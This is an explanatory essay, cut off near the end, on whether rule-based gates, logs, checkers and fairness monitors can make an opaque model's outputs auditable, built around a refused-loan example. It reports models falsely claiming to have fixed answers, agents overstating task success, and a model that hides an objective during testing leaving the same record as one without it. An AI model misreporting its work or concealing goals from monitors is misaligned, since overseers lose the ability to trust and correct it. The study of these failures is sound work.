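# Can external checks make an opaque AI model's outputs auditable?

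## What it means to call an opaque model's outputs auditable

An AI model is opaque to a checker who cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Many models in serious use are opaque. Banks use them for credit and fraud, and healthcare organisations use them to help decide which treatments to authorise. Often neither the organisation nor the people affected can follow how the model reached a particular answer. Organisations mostly respond by adding external checks, such as rule checks, logs and second models that review the first, and then describe the outputs as auditable. How much that description means depends on what someone wants to check.

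### Why a checker cannot read the model

Some models are opaque because their owners restrict access to them. A lender that rents a credit model from a vendor, for example, may only be able to send it applications and read the answers. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call this deliberate opacity. They say it is usually justified by trade secrecy or by the fear that loan applicants or job candidates who know the criteria will game them. They think neither justification should be taken at face value, because secrecy would also hide the errors of the firm asking for it. Disclosure seems to be getting worse among companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores these companies on openness, reports an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

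Other models stay opaque even to people with full access to them. A neural network consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large one has billions. An engineer can print every weight, trace every multiplication, and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a specific output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) examines training rather than the trained model, and concludes that full access to the learning mechanism does not make the learning intelligible either. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) draws much the same line between restricted access and opacity that remains with full access, calling opacity "shallow" when it comes from power structures and "standard" when it comes from the method of processing.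 It adds a "deep" variety, which concerns the informational content of the data and how well it holds up against new methods and additional data.

A court order or a contract can give outsiders access to a model that its owner withholds, but neither can make billions of weights understandable. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the difficulty of reading weights, and that difficulty doesn't justify withholding other information about the model. A firm can disclose the characteristics of the training data, the main design parameters and the error rates for different groups of people without anyone understanding the weights.

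### What sits around the model

A governance layer is everything an organisation places around a model to check, record, block or repair its outputs without changing the model. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, describes a small one with four steps. First, rules extract from the user's request whatever a program can check mechanically, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. The model then writes its answer, and a separate checker compares the answer with the extracted list. If an item fails, the layer prompts the model to repair the answer, and in the most careful setting it returns the original if the repair also fails. The rules and the checker, rather than the model, determine what the user asked for and whether the answer complies.

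The gate is the part that matters most for claims about auditing. It uses an input and an output to determine whether to release the output. Yuan's checker is a lenient gate because an answer that fails the check can still reach the user, whereas a lender's gate would withhold a letter that failed.

Logs run alongside the model. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a ledger that accepts new entries but no deletions. It links each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that later tampering can be detected. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model reports facts from a document, and rules outside the model decide which to accept. This outside layer stores each fact with its source, the model, the prompt version, the date and the reason for acceptance. It also records whether the passage the model quotes appears word for word in the source. Larger layers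 may add a second model as reviewer, cryptographic proof of which model ran, or batches of test queries from an outside auditor.

External checks don't require anyone to understand the model's weights. A large part of their appeal is that they can be used both when a vendor withholds the model and when its own developers don't understand how it works.

### What the word "auditable" applies to

Most writers treat auditability as a property of a system. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it as an AI system's capacity to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards. They distinguish it from transparency, which is whether information about the system is available, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system works. Both help an audit, but on their account a system can be auditable with little of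 either.

Auditability is hard to define precisely as a property of a whole system. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI agents that send messages and make payments, also calls auditability a system property. But its formal definition applies to one run of a system, and depends on a set of policies, the record that survives, and chosen thresholds for how complete that record must be. Changing the policies can change whether the run counts as auditable. The paper also proves that if a policy depends on a field the log never captures, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events the log holds. Suppose a lender's policy requires an officer to approve every refusal, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor may be able to establish from the log what the model answered and when, but not whether an officer approved the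 refusals, so there is no sensible single answer to whether the system is auditable.

The word "auditable" is clearer when applied to a claim. A claim about a system is auditable when someone independent of the system's operator can check it from evidence. Auditors already describe their work in roughly this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an audit as a rigorous evaluation of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" related to an AI system.

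Both "independent" and "evidence" are matters of degree. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and from third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own product an evaluation rather than an audit. Brundage and colleagues grade the evidence behind audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must take on the company's word. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels infeasible for now.

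### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's rules allow it to refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. The model refuses an applicant at 43%, and the refusal letter cites that ratio. Before the letter goes out, the gate checks that the figure matches her file, that the rule permits a refusal at 43%, and that the letter includes the notices required by law. It then releases the letter. The gate does not detect that the model approves applicants from other postcodes at the same ratio.

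Somebody who sets out to check this refusal could be checking any of five claims.

| Kind of claim | What it concerns | What it would say about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What people asked, what the system answered and did, and when | The model received this application on this date and answered "refuse" |
| Provenance | Which model, version and settings produced the output | The version that the lender approved for use produced this refusal |
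| Conformity | Whether one output satisfies a stated rule | The rule permits a refusal at 43%, and the letter has the required notices |
| Behaviour | How the model answers across many inputs, including inputs it has not yet seen | The model treats applicants at 43% alike wherever they live |
| Reasons | What actually led the model to the output | The model refused her because of her debt ratio |

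The gate checked only the conformity claim, and did so correctly. It read the application and the answer, but that does not show an outsider that the record is complete or that nobody edited it later. It did not check which version of the model ran. The behaviour claim is false, and the gate cannot detect this because it processes one application at a time and the evidence is in other people's files.

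The claim about reasons is the difficult one. The rule allows the lender to refuse above 40% but doesn't require it, so both a refusal and an approval at 43% comply. The ratio therefore can't explain why this applicant was refused when others with the same ratio were approved. The letter could still be partly right, since the model might have approved her at 30%, in which case her debts did contribute. But her postcode, or something correlated with it, seems to have tipped the decision, and the letter doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the letter could be true without the letter being a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what actually drove the output.

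### Narrower and wider uses

Much technical writing uses "auditable" in a more modest sense. Yuan calls a layer auditable if people can trace its failures to a particular step, which they can then fix and explain plainly. *NormCode* (2025) is motivated by a similar problem, in which step 7 of a 10-step chain produces an odd result and the developers cannot easily tell what input that step received. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) evaluates every stage of a reasoning pipeline separately so that developers can locate the stage that failed.

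Engineers need this, and it consists of a record claim and a conformity claim about each step. It is most useful when a step has failed. In the loan case, every step of the layer worked, so an engineer who went through the pipeline would find a correct figure, a correctly applied rule and a complete letter.

At the other extreme, *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, treats a system as auditable only if schools and universities can inspect its knowledge base and its reasoning. This requirement includes a reasons claim, and it is hard to see how the vendor of an opaque model would satisfy it.

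Banking has produced a term, "reconstructibility", that falls somewhere between. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, put a draft of 12 sound practices for AI out for comment. The FSB (2026) asked, among other things, whether its glossary definitions were clear. *Response to Consultation*, from AEPROSER, a Spanish trade association for outsourcing companies, proposes to separate reconstructibility from explainability, which concerns the model's behaviour and decision logic. It defines reconstructibility as an institution's ability to recover the chain that links data, models, decisions, human oversight and the people who answer for the result. The association warns that a bank may fail to produce this chain even when its model performs well and complies with the rules.

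Reconstructibility mostly means having a record of the decision, its provenance and the names of those responsible, which would be well worth having. AEPROSER also asked the FSB for a case study of a disputed credit decision. The refused loan would be an uncomfortable example because the lender could reconstruct the decision completely, down to the officer responsible, but the reconstruction would include nothing about approvals in other postcodes.

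Finance Watch, another respondent, was less hopeful, arguing in its *Response to Consultation* that the very nature of AI is at odds with accountability, responsibility and transparency in finance. The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. In it, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warns that less explainable models can undermine transparency.

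### Three positions

The dispute over external checks is to a large extent a dispute about which of the five claims matter.

One camp holds that an external layer supplies the accountability that matters. *Invisible Governance Is Not Enough*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's Futurium platform and not the Commission's view, argues that rules buried inside a platform leave it unclear who set a boundary and who answers for it, and that an outside framework can make both explicit. *Follow the Norm* (2026) goes further, arguing that accountability judges the explanation an actor offers to a forum and doesn't consider processes that nobody can observe. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers a black box with explicit, executable obligations to one that people trust on simulation statistics, although three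 of the four machine translations of English rules into code that it accepted contained silent errors. The refused applicant has a rule, a figure and a letter that she can contest, which this camp considers most of what accountability requires.

Sceptics such as Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reply that behavioural evidence cannot support claims now based on it, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They accept behavioural tests for narrower matters, such as demographic bias, so they would presumably accept using queries to look for the postcode pattern.

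Cen and Alur think that whether an output can be audited depends on the claim being checked and the auditor's access. They would give every auditor at least black-box access, which means being able to send the model queries and see its answers. They would give more access where the question requires it, because an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activations. Diakopoulos likewise says that access must fit the scope of the audit. An auditor with black-box access to the lender's model could resubmit the refused application with only the postcode changed, which would be impossible with just the applicant's file.

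## How a rule-based gate works and how well it performs

The lender's gate compares a refusal letter with a file and a rule, which programs do well. Turning a requirement into something a program can check is harder, and so is deciding what happens to a letter that fails. Yuan's layer is a useful case because Yuan measured these steps separately and published the failures along with the gains.

The study is also small. Yuan, an independent researcher, ran it on 329 Chinese prompts with four models from the Qwen family, the largest of which has 14 billion weights. Yuan personally labelled 20 prompts. Two AI models did most of the labelling, and one of them, a version of Claude, had also helped to write the tests and draft the report. The prompts are writing tasks with explicit requests, such as a maximum length or a required word, so the results are better evidence of how such a gate can fail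 than of how often a lender's gate would.

### The loop

Rules first search the user's message, without using a model, for requests that a program can check, including length, number of items, format, title, required and forbidden words, and the language of the answer. The model then writes its answer, while the layer counts characters and can control when the answer ends, so that the model doesn't have to count. A separate checker, which shares no code with the first step, measures the answer against each request found.

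The precise definition of "kept" used here may differ from what users expect. If a user asks for about 200 characters, an answer with 160 to 240 passes, not counting punctuation. A request for five points means at least five, so an answer with seven also passes.

When an item fails, the layer can respond in three ways. In a whole-answer retry, it prompts the model for one complete rewrite, listing the failed items and the target values. A local patch changes only the failing part, if the layer can locate it. The conservative strategy tries mechanical fixes and then the local patch, keeps the result only if every item passes, and otherwise returns the original answer.

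Yuan does not claim that this loop is new. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model look up evidence with a search engine or run code, use the results to write a critique of its own answer, and then revise the answer. On one set of ambiguous questions, self-criticism helped an older OpenAI model only when it could search. The model gave exactly the right answer 44.2% of the time when it reasoned step by step, 50.0% when it criticised its answers with the help of search, and 42.0% when it criticised them without search.

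*Divide-Verify-Refine* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Yuan's design. In its system, DVR, a model splits an instruction into separate constraints and picks a checking tool for each. The tools return specific feedback, for example that a response has six sentences and should have four, and the model revises the response. With six constraints in one instruction, an 8-billion-weight Llama model satisfied all of them 25.3% of the time on its own and 49.6% of the time with DVR. The researchers also tested three small models on judging whether a response met a constraint. The models were right 53% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

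The main difference is whether rules or a model interprets the request. Yuan uses rules because they don't depend on a model's interpretation, but rules can miss phrasings nobody anticipated. A model handles varied language better but makes its own mistakes. In DVR, the three smaller models picked exactly the right set of tools for 53% to 68% of instructions, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so for 86%.

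Commercial tools let the customer choose what happens when an output fails a check. Guardrails AI's documentation, *Error and Remediation*, lists seven options, including asking the model again, fixing the output automatically, withholding it, and only logging the failure. In its example, a check for toxic language rejects "damn you!" and the automatic fix returns "you!". Two companies could both truthfully say that they validate every output, even if one blocks the failures and the other releases them. An auditor therefore needs to know which option a company chose as well as which rule it applies.

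### How much the loop improved compliance

Yuan counted the answers that met every request the layer had identified. The table shows these counts for whole-answer retry, out of 329 prompts per model. The reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Model alone | With the layer | Added generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 167 | 259 | 66% |
| 7B | 209 | 284 | 54% |
| 14B | 215 | 281 | 53% |
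| 7B reasoning | 170 | 238 | 43% |

The compliance counts come from a rerun after Yuan corrected how the layer counts length, but the times come from the version before the correction. In the rerun, 75 more of the 7B model's answers passed, and none that had passed before failed.

These counts slightly overstate performance in both columns, because Yuan scored 25 of the 329 prompts as full passes when the reader found nothing to check in them. Without those prompts, the 7B model still makes a large gain, from 184 to 259 out of 304, or from about 61% to 85%.

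Some of the improvement might have come from giving the model a second try. To test this, Yuan told the model to answer again and meet all the requirements, without naming the one it had missed. The 7B model gained 12 passing answers and lost 10. With the full layer, under the same checker and before the length correction, it gained 57 and lost 3. A second try with that message therefore doesn't explain the result. But we can't tell from this comparison what does, because the full layer also controlled length while the model was writing.

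It is less certain whether users would prefer the compliant answers. For 90 prompts that had needed a repair, the two AI annotators saw the original answer beside the repaired versions and marked every acceptable one. The Claude annotator accepted only a repaired version in 49 cases and only the original in 7. For the second annotator, a GPT model, the split was 18 to 12, which could easily be chance. When Yuan discounted accepted answers that were too short, the splits became 43 to 3 and 19 to 0. But Yuan adopted that rule after seeing the labels, and the annotators had up to three repaired versions to accept but only one original. No single repair strategy consistently beat the original.

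In earlier work on samples of real Chinese conversations, Yuan measured an effect close to zero, mainly because people rarely stated explicit constraints. Regulated letters contain many such constraints, so a lender might benefit more, but Yuan did not test that.

### What repair costs

Reading and checking took at most 0.035 seconds per prompt. Generating a second answer accounted for nearly all the added time in the table. Systems that retry more often take longer. In a small timing test by Zhang and colleagues, a response took 5.91 seconds without DVR and 33.91 seconds with DVR set to five attempts.

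The damage to content is more worrying. The annotators judged 60 answers from the 3B model and 60 from the 14B model, all of which had needed repair. Whole-answer retry made 52% to 78% of the originally usable answers unusable, depending on the model and the annotator. The range was 41% to 65% for the local patch and 21% to 28% for the conservative strategy. At most three unusable answers in any group of 60 became usable. The two annotators agreed only moderately, but both found that far more answers became unusable than became usable.

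A rewrite that fixes a failed check can also make the answer worse. Suppose a lender's model omits a required notice from a letter, and the gate sends it back for a rewrite. The new letter includes the notice but drops a paragraph explaining which documents the applicant could send to have the decision reviewed. If no rule requires that paragraph, the gate passes the letter. A lender would probably do better to hold a letter that fails the check for an employee than to let the model rewrite it.

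Three times, when requests were hard to satisfy, contradictory or misread, the reasoning model reasoned in circles until it ran out of its generation budget and returned nothing. Yuan's rules can often detect a contradiction (13 of 15 in one test and 8 of 10 in another), but the layer does not yet ask the user which request to drop.

### Requests that the layer never reads

Yuan tested the reader on requests in phrasings it had not seen. The reader found 22 of 35 requests in one test and 32 of 38 in a later one. The tests also contained trap sentences that look like requests but are not, such as reports of what somebody else said. In each test, the reader misclassified 6 of 40 traps (15%) as requests.

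If the reader mistakes a trap for a request, the item appears on the list, and someone who compares the list with the message can see that the user never asked for it. If the reader misses a request, the checker has no item to compare with the answer, so it reports no failure and the layer attempts no repair. The log for that answer is the same as if the user had never made the request.

As an example, we assume that the model satisfies 70 of 100 newly phrased requests without help and that the layer repairs every failure it detects. We chose both assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, and the second is generous.

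- At the first test's rate of 63%, the reader finds 63 requests and the log shows all 63 kept. Of the 37 it missed, the model keeps about 26 and breaks about 11. The log shows 100% compliance and the true figure is 89%.
- At the second test's rate of 84%, the reader finds 84 and misses 16, of which the model breaks about 5. The log again shows 100%, and the true figure is 95%.

Nobody could tell from the pass rate which reader was in use. A tamper-evident log wouldn't help either, because it would preserve an incomplete list. To find the 11 broken requests, an auditor would need the original messages and would have to reread them independently.

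Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their scoring. They built the test instructions and knew every constraint in them, so a response that broke a constraint counted against DVR even if the model had failed to pick that constraint out. Yuan's scores cover only the constraints the reader found, so a weak reader could make Yuan's gains look better. The two sets of gains are therefore not comparable.

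A lender's task is easier because its rules come from policy and law, so it can write them into the gate once instead of extracting them from each message. But someone still has to translate the rules into code, and the silent errors in the Wolfram Language translations suggest that this step can also go wrong without any warning. Suppose the lender's policy requires staff to use an applicant's normal salary if she is on parental leave, and nobody adds that rule to the gate. The gate would calculate her ratio from her reduced pay, get 43%, and record a pass.

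### When the checker is wrong

The checker can give the wrong verdict even when the reader finds the request. Yuan had two AI auditors examine 214 verdicts from the original checker. The checker did worst on items where it first has to work out the structure of an answer, such as how many points it makes or whether it has a title. Of the 94 "violated" verdicts on these items, the first auditor found that 30 were right, 49 were the checker's errors and 15 came from a misread request. For example, the checker had failed to recognise numbered lists as lists, and had treated the same word in Traditional and Simplified Chinese characters as two different words.

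False alarms are harmful because they can trigger a rewrite of an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Missed violations seem rarer. The audit found no measurement error in 60 sampled "kept" verdicts, although a sample that size can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. Simple checks, such as those for length and forbidden characters, were mostly reliable.

Yuan then corrected the checker, and the number of passes for the 7B model alone rose from 186 to 209, although its answers had not changed. That increase is a good reason to ask how a checker was tested before relying on a compliance rate. The corrected checker got all 77 structural items in the audit sample right, compared with 25 for the original, but Yuan had used those same items to find the faults and had no fresh set to test it on.

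A bad enough checker can cancel the benefit of the loop. Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into their counting tools. With accurate tools, responses met limits on the number of sentences 74.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the model alone. The rate fell to 56.5% when the tool was consistently off by four sentences, a large error for limits of three to five sentences. For word limits, the loop kept most of its advantage even when the counter was off by 20 words.

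### The model's report on its own repairs

Yuan tested whether the 7B model could report its own fixes, which would take less work than checking them externally. Yuan told the model what was wrong and asked it to change only those parts and report on each. Of the 25 items the model reported as fixed, 18 were not. In 13 of the 27 responses, it returned the report without the answer. The models also made 29 unprompted claims about length, of which 16 were false, including one that an answer exceeded the required 501 characters when it had 438.

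These are small numbers from small models, but larger experiments support the same conclusion. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) used a word game that ranks every guess exactly by its closeness to a hidden word. With each guess, a model stated the probability that it would rank in the top 100. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model stated an average probability of 47.7%, but only 10.0% of its guesses ranked that high. Across three model families, stated confidence was 4.8 to 9.3 times the actual success rate.

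The newest models do better but are still unreliable. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models controlled a robot, and an independent program checked whether each attempt had worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts in one set-up and 26.8% in another. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), both companies now report on such false claims in the documents they publish about their models.

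Agents that write software make similar mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of its cases, or 69.3%, as overstatements of success. One agent announced "All tasks complete" after two relevant tests passed, although its code could exit before creating the database indexes the task required.

A model's statement that it fixed a letter is weak evidence that it did, so the log needs to show whether the model reported the fix or the checker confirmed it on the final text. Without that information, an entry that reads "notice added" is worth little.

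### Matching figures against documents

A lender's gate also has to check figures that a model has taken from documents. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe their company FlowX.AI's design for this in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. When a model extracts a total, a program searches for it in the source document and gives it a score. The program adds 0.30 if the total appears there exactly, 0.40 if it is next to a label such as "Total Due:", 0.15 if it has a valid format and 0.15 if it is within a plausible range.

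In the worked example, the correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, which does not appear in the document, the score drops to 0.30. The program also checks whether the lines add up to the total, and sends the document to a person if the result is poor. With the same weights, a genuine number copied from the wrong line would score 0.60, so whether it passed would depend on the threshold the operator chose.

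This is a better basis for trust than the model's stated confidence. The lender's gate could find the applicant's income and debt payments in her file and recalculate the 43% ratio. But it could not detect that the file still lists a loan she has repaid, and confirming the ratio would not show whether it led the model to refuse her.

Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of the matching on 2,700 model responses in which people had marked unsupported passages. They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that were faulty with the share of faulty responses that it flagged, and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.776 on text written from structured records and about 0.34 on summaries and answers to questions. They conclude that matching is a strong detector for structured data and a weak one for free text.

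The higher score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged all 900 responses based on records would have scored 0.78. The published figures imply that about 580 of those responses were faulty and that the program flagged about 840. Nearly half of the 60 or so it let through were faulty. This may be partly because the researchers set a single threshold for all three kinds of text. On a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.667 for the responses based on records, so the matching does work better than chance.

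The test also reversed the lender's task, because the models wrote text from a record instead of extracting figures from a document. Discarding the lowest-scoring half of all the responses raised the share without unsupported passages from 65.1% to 76.0%. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the paper's title suggests. A second model acting as judge ranked the responses considerably more accurately than the matching did.

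### Recomputing results and rerunning the system

Anyone can repeat part of the work that showed the 7B model going from 209 to 284 passes, by running the corrected checker on the model's answers and counting the passes. Yuan published the checker and the answers, along with the prompts and the list of requests for each prompt, and calls such results recomputable. Outsiders cannot rebuild the finding about the 18 unfixed items from the raw answers, because the programs behind it depend on internal files, but they can compare it with published summaries.

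To rerun the system on new prompts, an outsider would need the reading rules, the thresholds and the repair code, which Yuan has not published and will share only on request and after review. The reader is therefore the part that outsiders can test least, even though its misses are the errors that leave no trace. Outsiders can check the 329 prompts by hand for requests missing from the lists, but they can't find out how the reader would handle a phrasing that isn't in those prompts.

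A lender could offer a regulator the same arrangement by handing over past applications, the letters and a copy of the checker. The regulator could then confirm that every refusal met the 40% rule as the checker encodes it, which is a conformity claim about each letter. The claim that the gate will stop a faulty letter next month is a behaviour claim about the gate. To check it, the regulator would need to submit letters with deliberate mistakes and see which ones the gate releases.

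## What can and cannot be decided from an output

Even if the lender's gate had the right rules and never measured anything wrongly, it would still release the refusal letter and miss the postcode pattern. The information the gate receives limits what it can detect.

### The same-output argument

A gate is a function g(x, y) that takes an application x and everything the model returns, y, and outputs "release" or "hold". If two models f and h return the same thing for an application, so that f(x) = h(x), then g(x, f(x)) = g(x, h(x)). The gate therefore returns the same verdict for both models, whatever differs inside them.

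No gate g that sees only the input x and the output y can distinguish two models that return the same y for x. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't change this, because the stated reasons become part of y, and two different models can write the same text. To tell the models apart, a gate would need something besides x and y, such as a second answer from the same model, a reading of its internal activations or a proof of which model ran.

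Three possible models of the lender's show how far this goes:

- Model A refuses every applicant whose debt ratio exceeds 40%.
- Model B refuses applicants above 40% only if they live in certain postcodes.
- Model C sorts applicants into two groups by postcode and applies a separate limit to each group. Both limits happen to be 40%.

| Application | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43%, the refused applicant's postcode | refuse | refuse | refuse |
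| 43%, a postcode not on B's list | refuse | approve | refuse |
| 38%, any postcode | approve | approve | approve |

When the letter arrives, the gate has only the first row, where all three models agree. The second row separates A from B, but to get it someone has to run the model again and happen to pick a postcode where B doesn't refuse. If B refuses in 30 of 100 postcodes, a different postcode chosen at random has a 70 in 99 chance of falling outside those 30. If B refuses in all postcodes but one, the chance is 1 in 99.

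No additional row could distinguish A from C, because they compute the same function in different ways. This does not harm the applicant today, since C treats her exactly as A would. A regulator might still want to know which model the lender has, because later changing one of C's two limits would turn it into a version of B. Changing A's single limit would not do this, because A does not use the postcode.

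Some questions about a model can be decided without knowing how it reaches its outputs. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) deals with causal fairness, which asks whether changing a sensitive input can change the classification. The paper proves that causal fairness can be decided just from which inputs lead to which outcomes, without the intermediate steps of the network's computation. An auditor who wants to know whether postcodes change decisions therefore doesn't need to see inside the model, so long as the auditor can establish its answer to every input, which is hard to do for most models.

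### What a monitor can enforce

Computer-security researchers worked out the limits of such checks long before anyone applied them to language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms, such as firewalls, that monitor a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "no bad thing ever happens".

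Three conditions define the class. Whether a run complies with the policy must depend on that run alone, no later event may repair a violation, and every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file, so the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet. The equivalent rule for the lender would be that it may not send a refusal letter before an officer has approved it.

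A promise that every applicant will eventually get an answer is not a safety property, because an answer could still come after any wait. Schneider points out that adding a maximum waiting time makes it one. Even then, a gate may be unable to enforce it, because the gate can hold back a letter but cannot stop the deadline from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

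Equal treatment fails the first condition. Schneider points out that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs. Likewise, nothing in the refused applicant's file shows whether her postcode affected the decision, because that depends on what would have happened with a different postcode.

Adding more gates does not help enforce equal treatment if each gate checks only one run at a time. Schneider shows that several monitors working in tandem enforce all of their policies together, so the combination still checks only one run at a time.

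The lender could ensure equal treatment indirectly by enforcing a stricter rule that implies it. If the gate blocked every approval with a ratio above 40% and every refusal with a ratio below it, applicants at 43% would be treated the same wherever they lived. But the ratio would then decide every case, leaving the lender with no discretion and little need for the model.

Some gates rewrite an output instead of stopping it, as Yuan's repair loop does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed. A gate is not transparent if, after a false alarm, it rewrites a good letter and loses a useful paragraph.

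Monitors that edit can enforce more than safety properties, such as a policy that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt has to stop the program at its first action, because the audit has not happened yet. An editing monitor can hold the actions back while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them together once the audit takes place, much as a database handles a transaction. The lender could hold the ledger entry, the notice to the credit bureau and the letter until an officer has reviewed the case.

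This stops working when an action needs a response from outside. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. Editing also does not remove the restriction that matters for the postcodes, because a monitor still observes only individual runs, as Ligatti and colleagues say.

### Properties of pairs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave a name to the policies that this restriction excludes. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by the set of all its possible runs. "The average response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run violates it depends on the other runs.

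Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k runs. An ordinary safety property is 1-safety. Equal treatment at 43% is 2-safety, since two applications that differ only in postcode and get different answers are enough to violate it. *CertiFair* (2022) observes that a single input can show that a small disturbance flips a neural network's classification, but a counterexample to individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, takes a pair of inputs.

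Clarkson and Schneider also proved that k-safety reduces to ordinary safety if k copies of the system run side by side and count as one system. *CertiFair* joins two copies of a network for this purpose. The lender's gate could do something similar by running every application twice, the second time with a different postcode, and holding any refusal where the answers differ. The gate would then be a function g(x, y, y′), where y′ is the second answer, and it could have caught model B before the letter went out. This takes an extra query for each alternative postcode, and the check covers only the pairs that the gate runs.

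One pair of matched cases treated differently refutes a claim of equal treatment, but pairs treated alike do not prove it until they cover every possibility. Claims about averages are even harder to decide. No finite set of runs strictly refutes a claim about average response time, because enough quick responses later could bring the average down. Similarly, a large gap between two postcodes' approval rates in the first thousand decisions would make it improbable that the rates are equal over all applications, past and future, but would not contradict that claim.

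Much depends on what counts as one run. If each application is a run, the gate has only a single decision to check. If the lender's whole year is one run, a monitor that stores past decisions can compare applicants. Gupta and Henzinger (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built monitors that raise an alarm whenever two similar past inputs led to dissimilar outputs. The main technical difficulty is searching the history fast enough for inputs close to each new one. For comparisons between groups, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, designed monitors that update an estimate of the bias, with an error bound, after every decision. Their method requires no knowledge of the model beyond the assumption that it has the statistical structure of a Markov chain.

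*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) recommends such monitors as third-party watchdogs because they don't depend on how the monitored system is built. They would be a clear improvement for the lender over a gate that keeps no record of past files. But a monitor can compare only people who applied. If nobody with similar finances applied from another postcode, B's history contains no suspicious pair. A and C would produce identical histories and reports.

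### Outputs that come with a certificate

A checker can verify some claims from the output alone. Suppose the lender has to divide its loan officers into two review panels so that nobody sits with a relative, and an opaque program proposes a division. The checker goes through the list of related pairs and checks whether the program separated every pair. If it did, the division is correct, even if the program is faulty or malicious.

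The program can prove a negative answer too. If no division works, there is always a ring containing an odd number of people, each related to the next, such as three siblings. People in the ring would have to alternate between the panels, which is impossible with an odd number. The program returns the ring, and the checker confirms the relationships in it.

Computer scientists call a program that produces such evidence a certifying algorithm, and the evidence a certificate. The study of checking individual outputs, instead of proving the whole program correct, goes back to Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's work on program checking in the late 1980s. Users need to trust only the checker, which is usually far simpler than the program. The checker must be sound, which here means it never accepts a false claim.

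The best argument for gates appears in *Position* (2026), a paper on solving constraint problems with neural networks. It proposes that an untrusted model suggest answers and a sound symbolic checker decide which ones to accept. If a second neural network does the checking, soundness is only probabilistic. The paper adds that even strong learned checkers accept false answers too often to keep violations under its own limit of 1%.

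The lender could attach a certificate to its refusal letter: monthly debt payments of €1,290, monthly income of €3,000, and a ratio of 43%, which is above the 40% limit. Anyone can check the arithmetic. But the certificate proves only that the rule permits the refusal, and models A, B and C could all attach the same one. Even with the panels, a valid division doesn't explain why the program chose it over another valid one.

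### Proofs about ordinary claims

Most claims in letters and reports are not mathematical, so someone has to turn them into formulas before a proof checker can help. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, did this for claims about tables. Ren's system uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, whose kernel checks every step.

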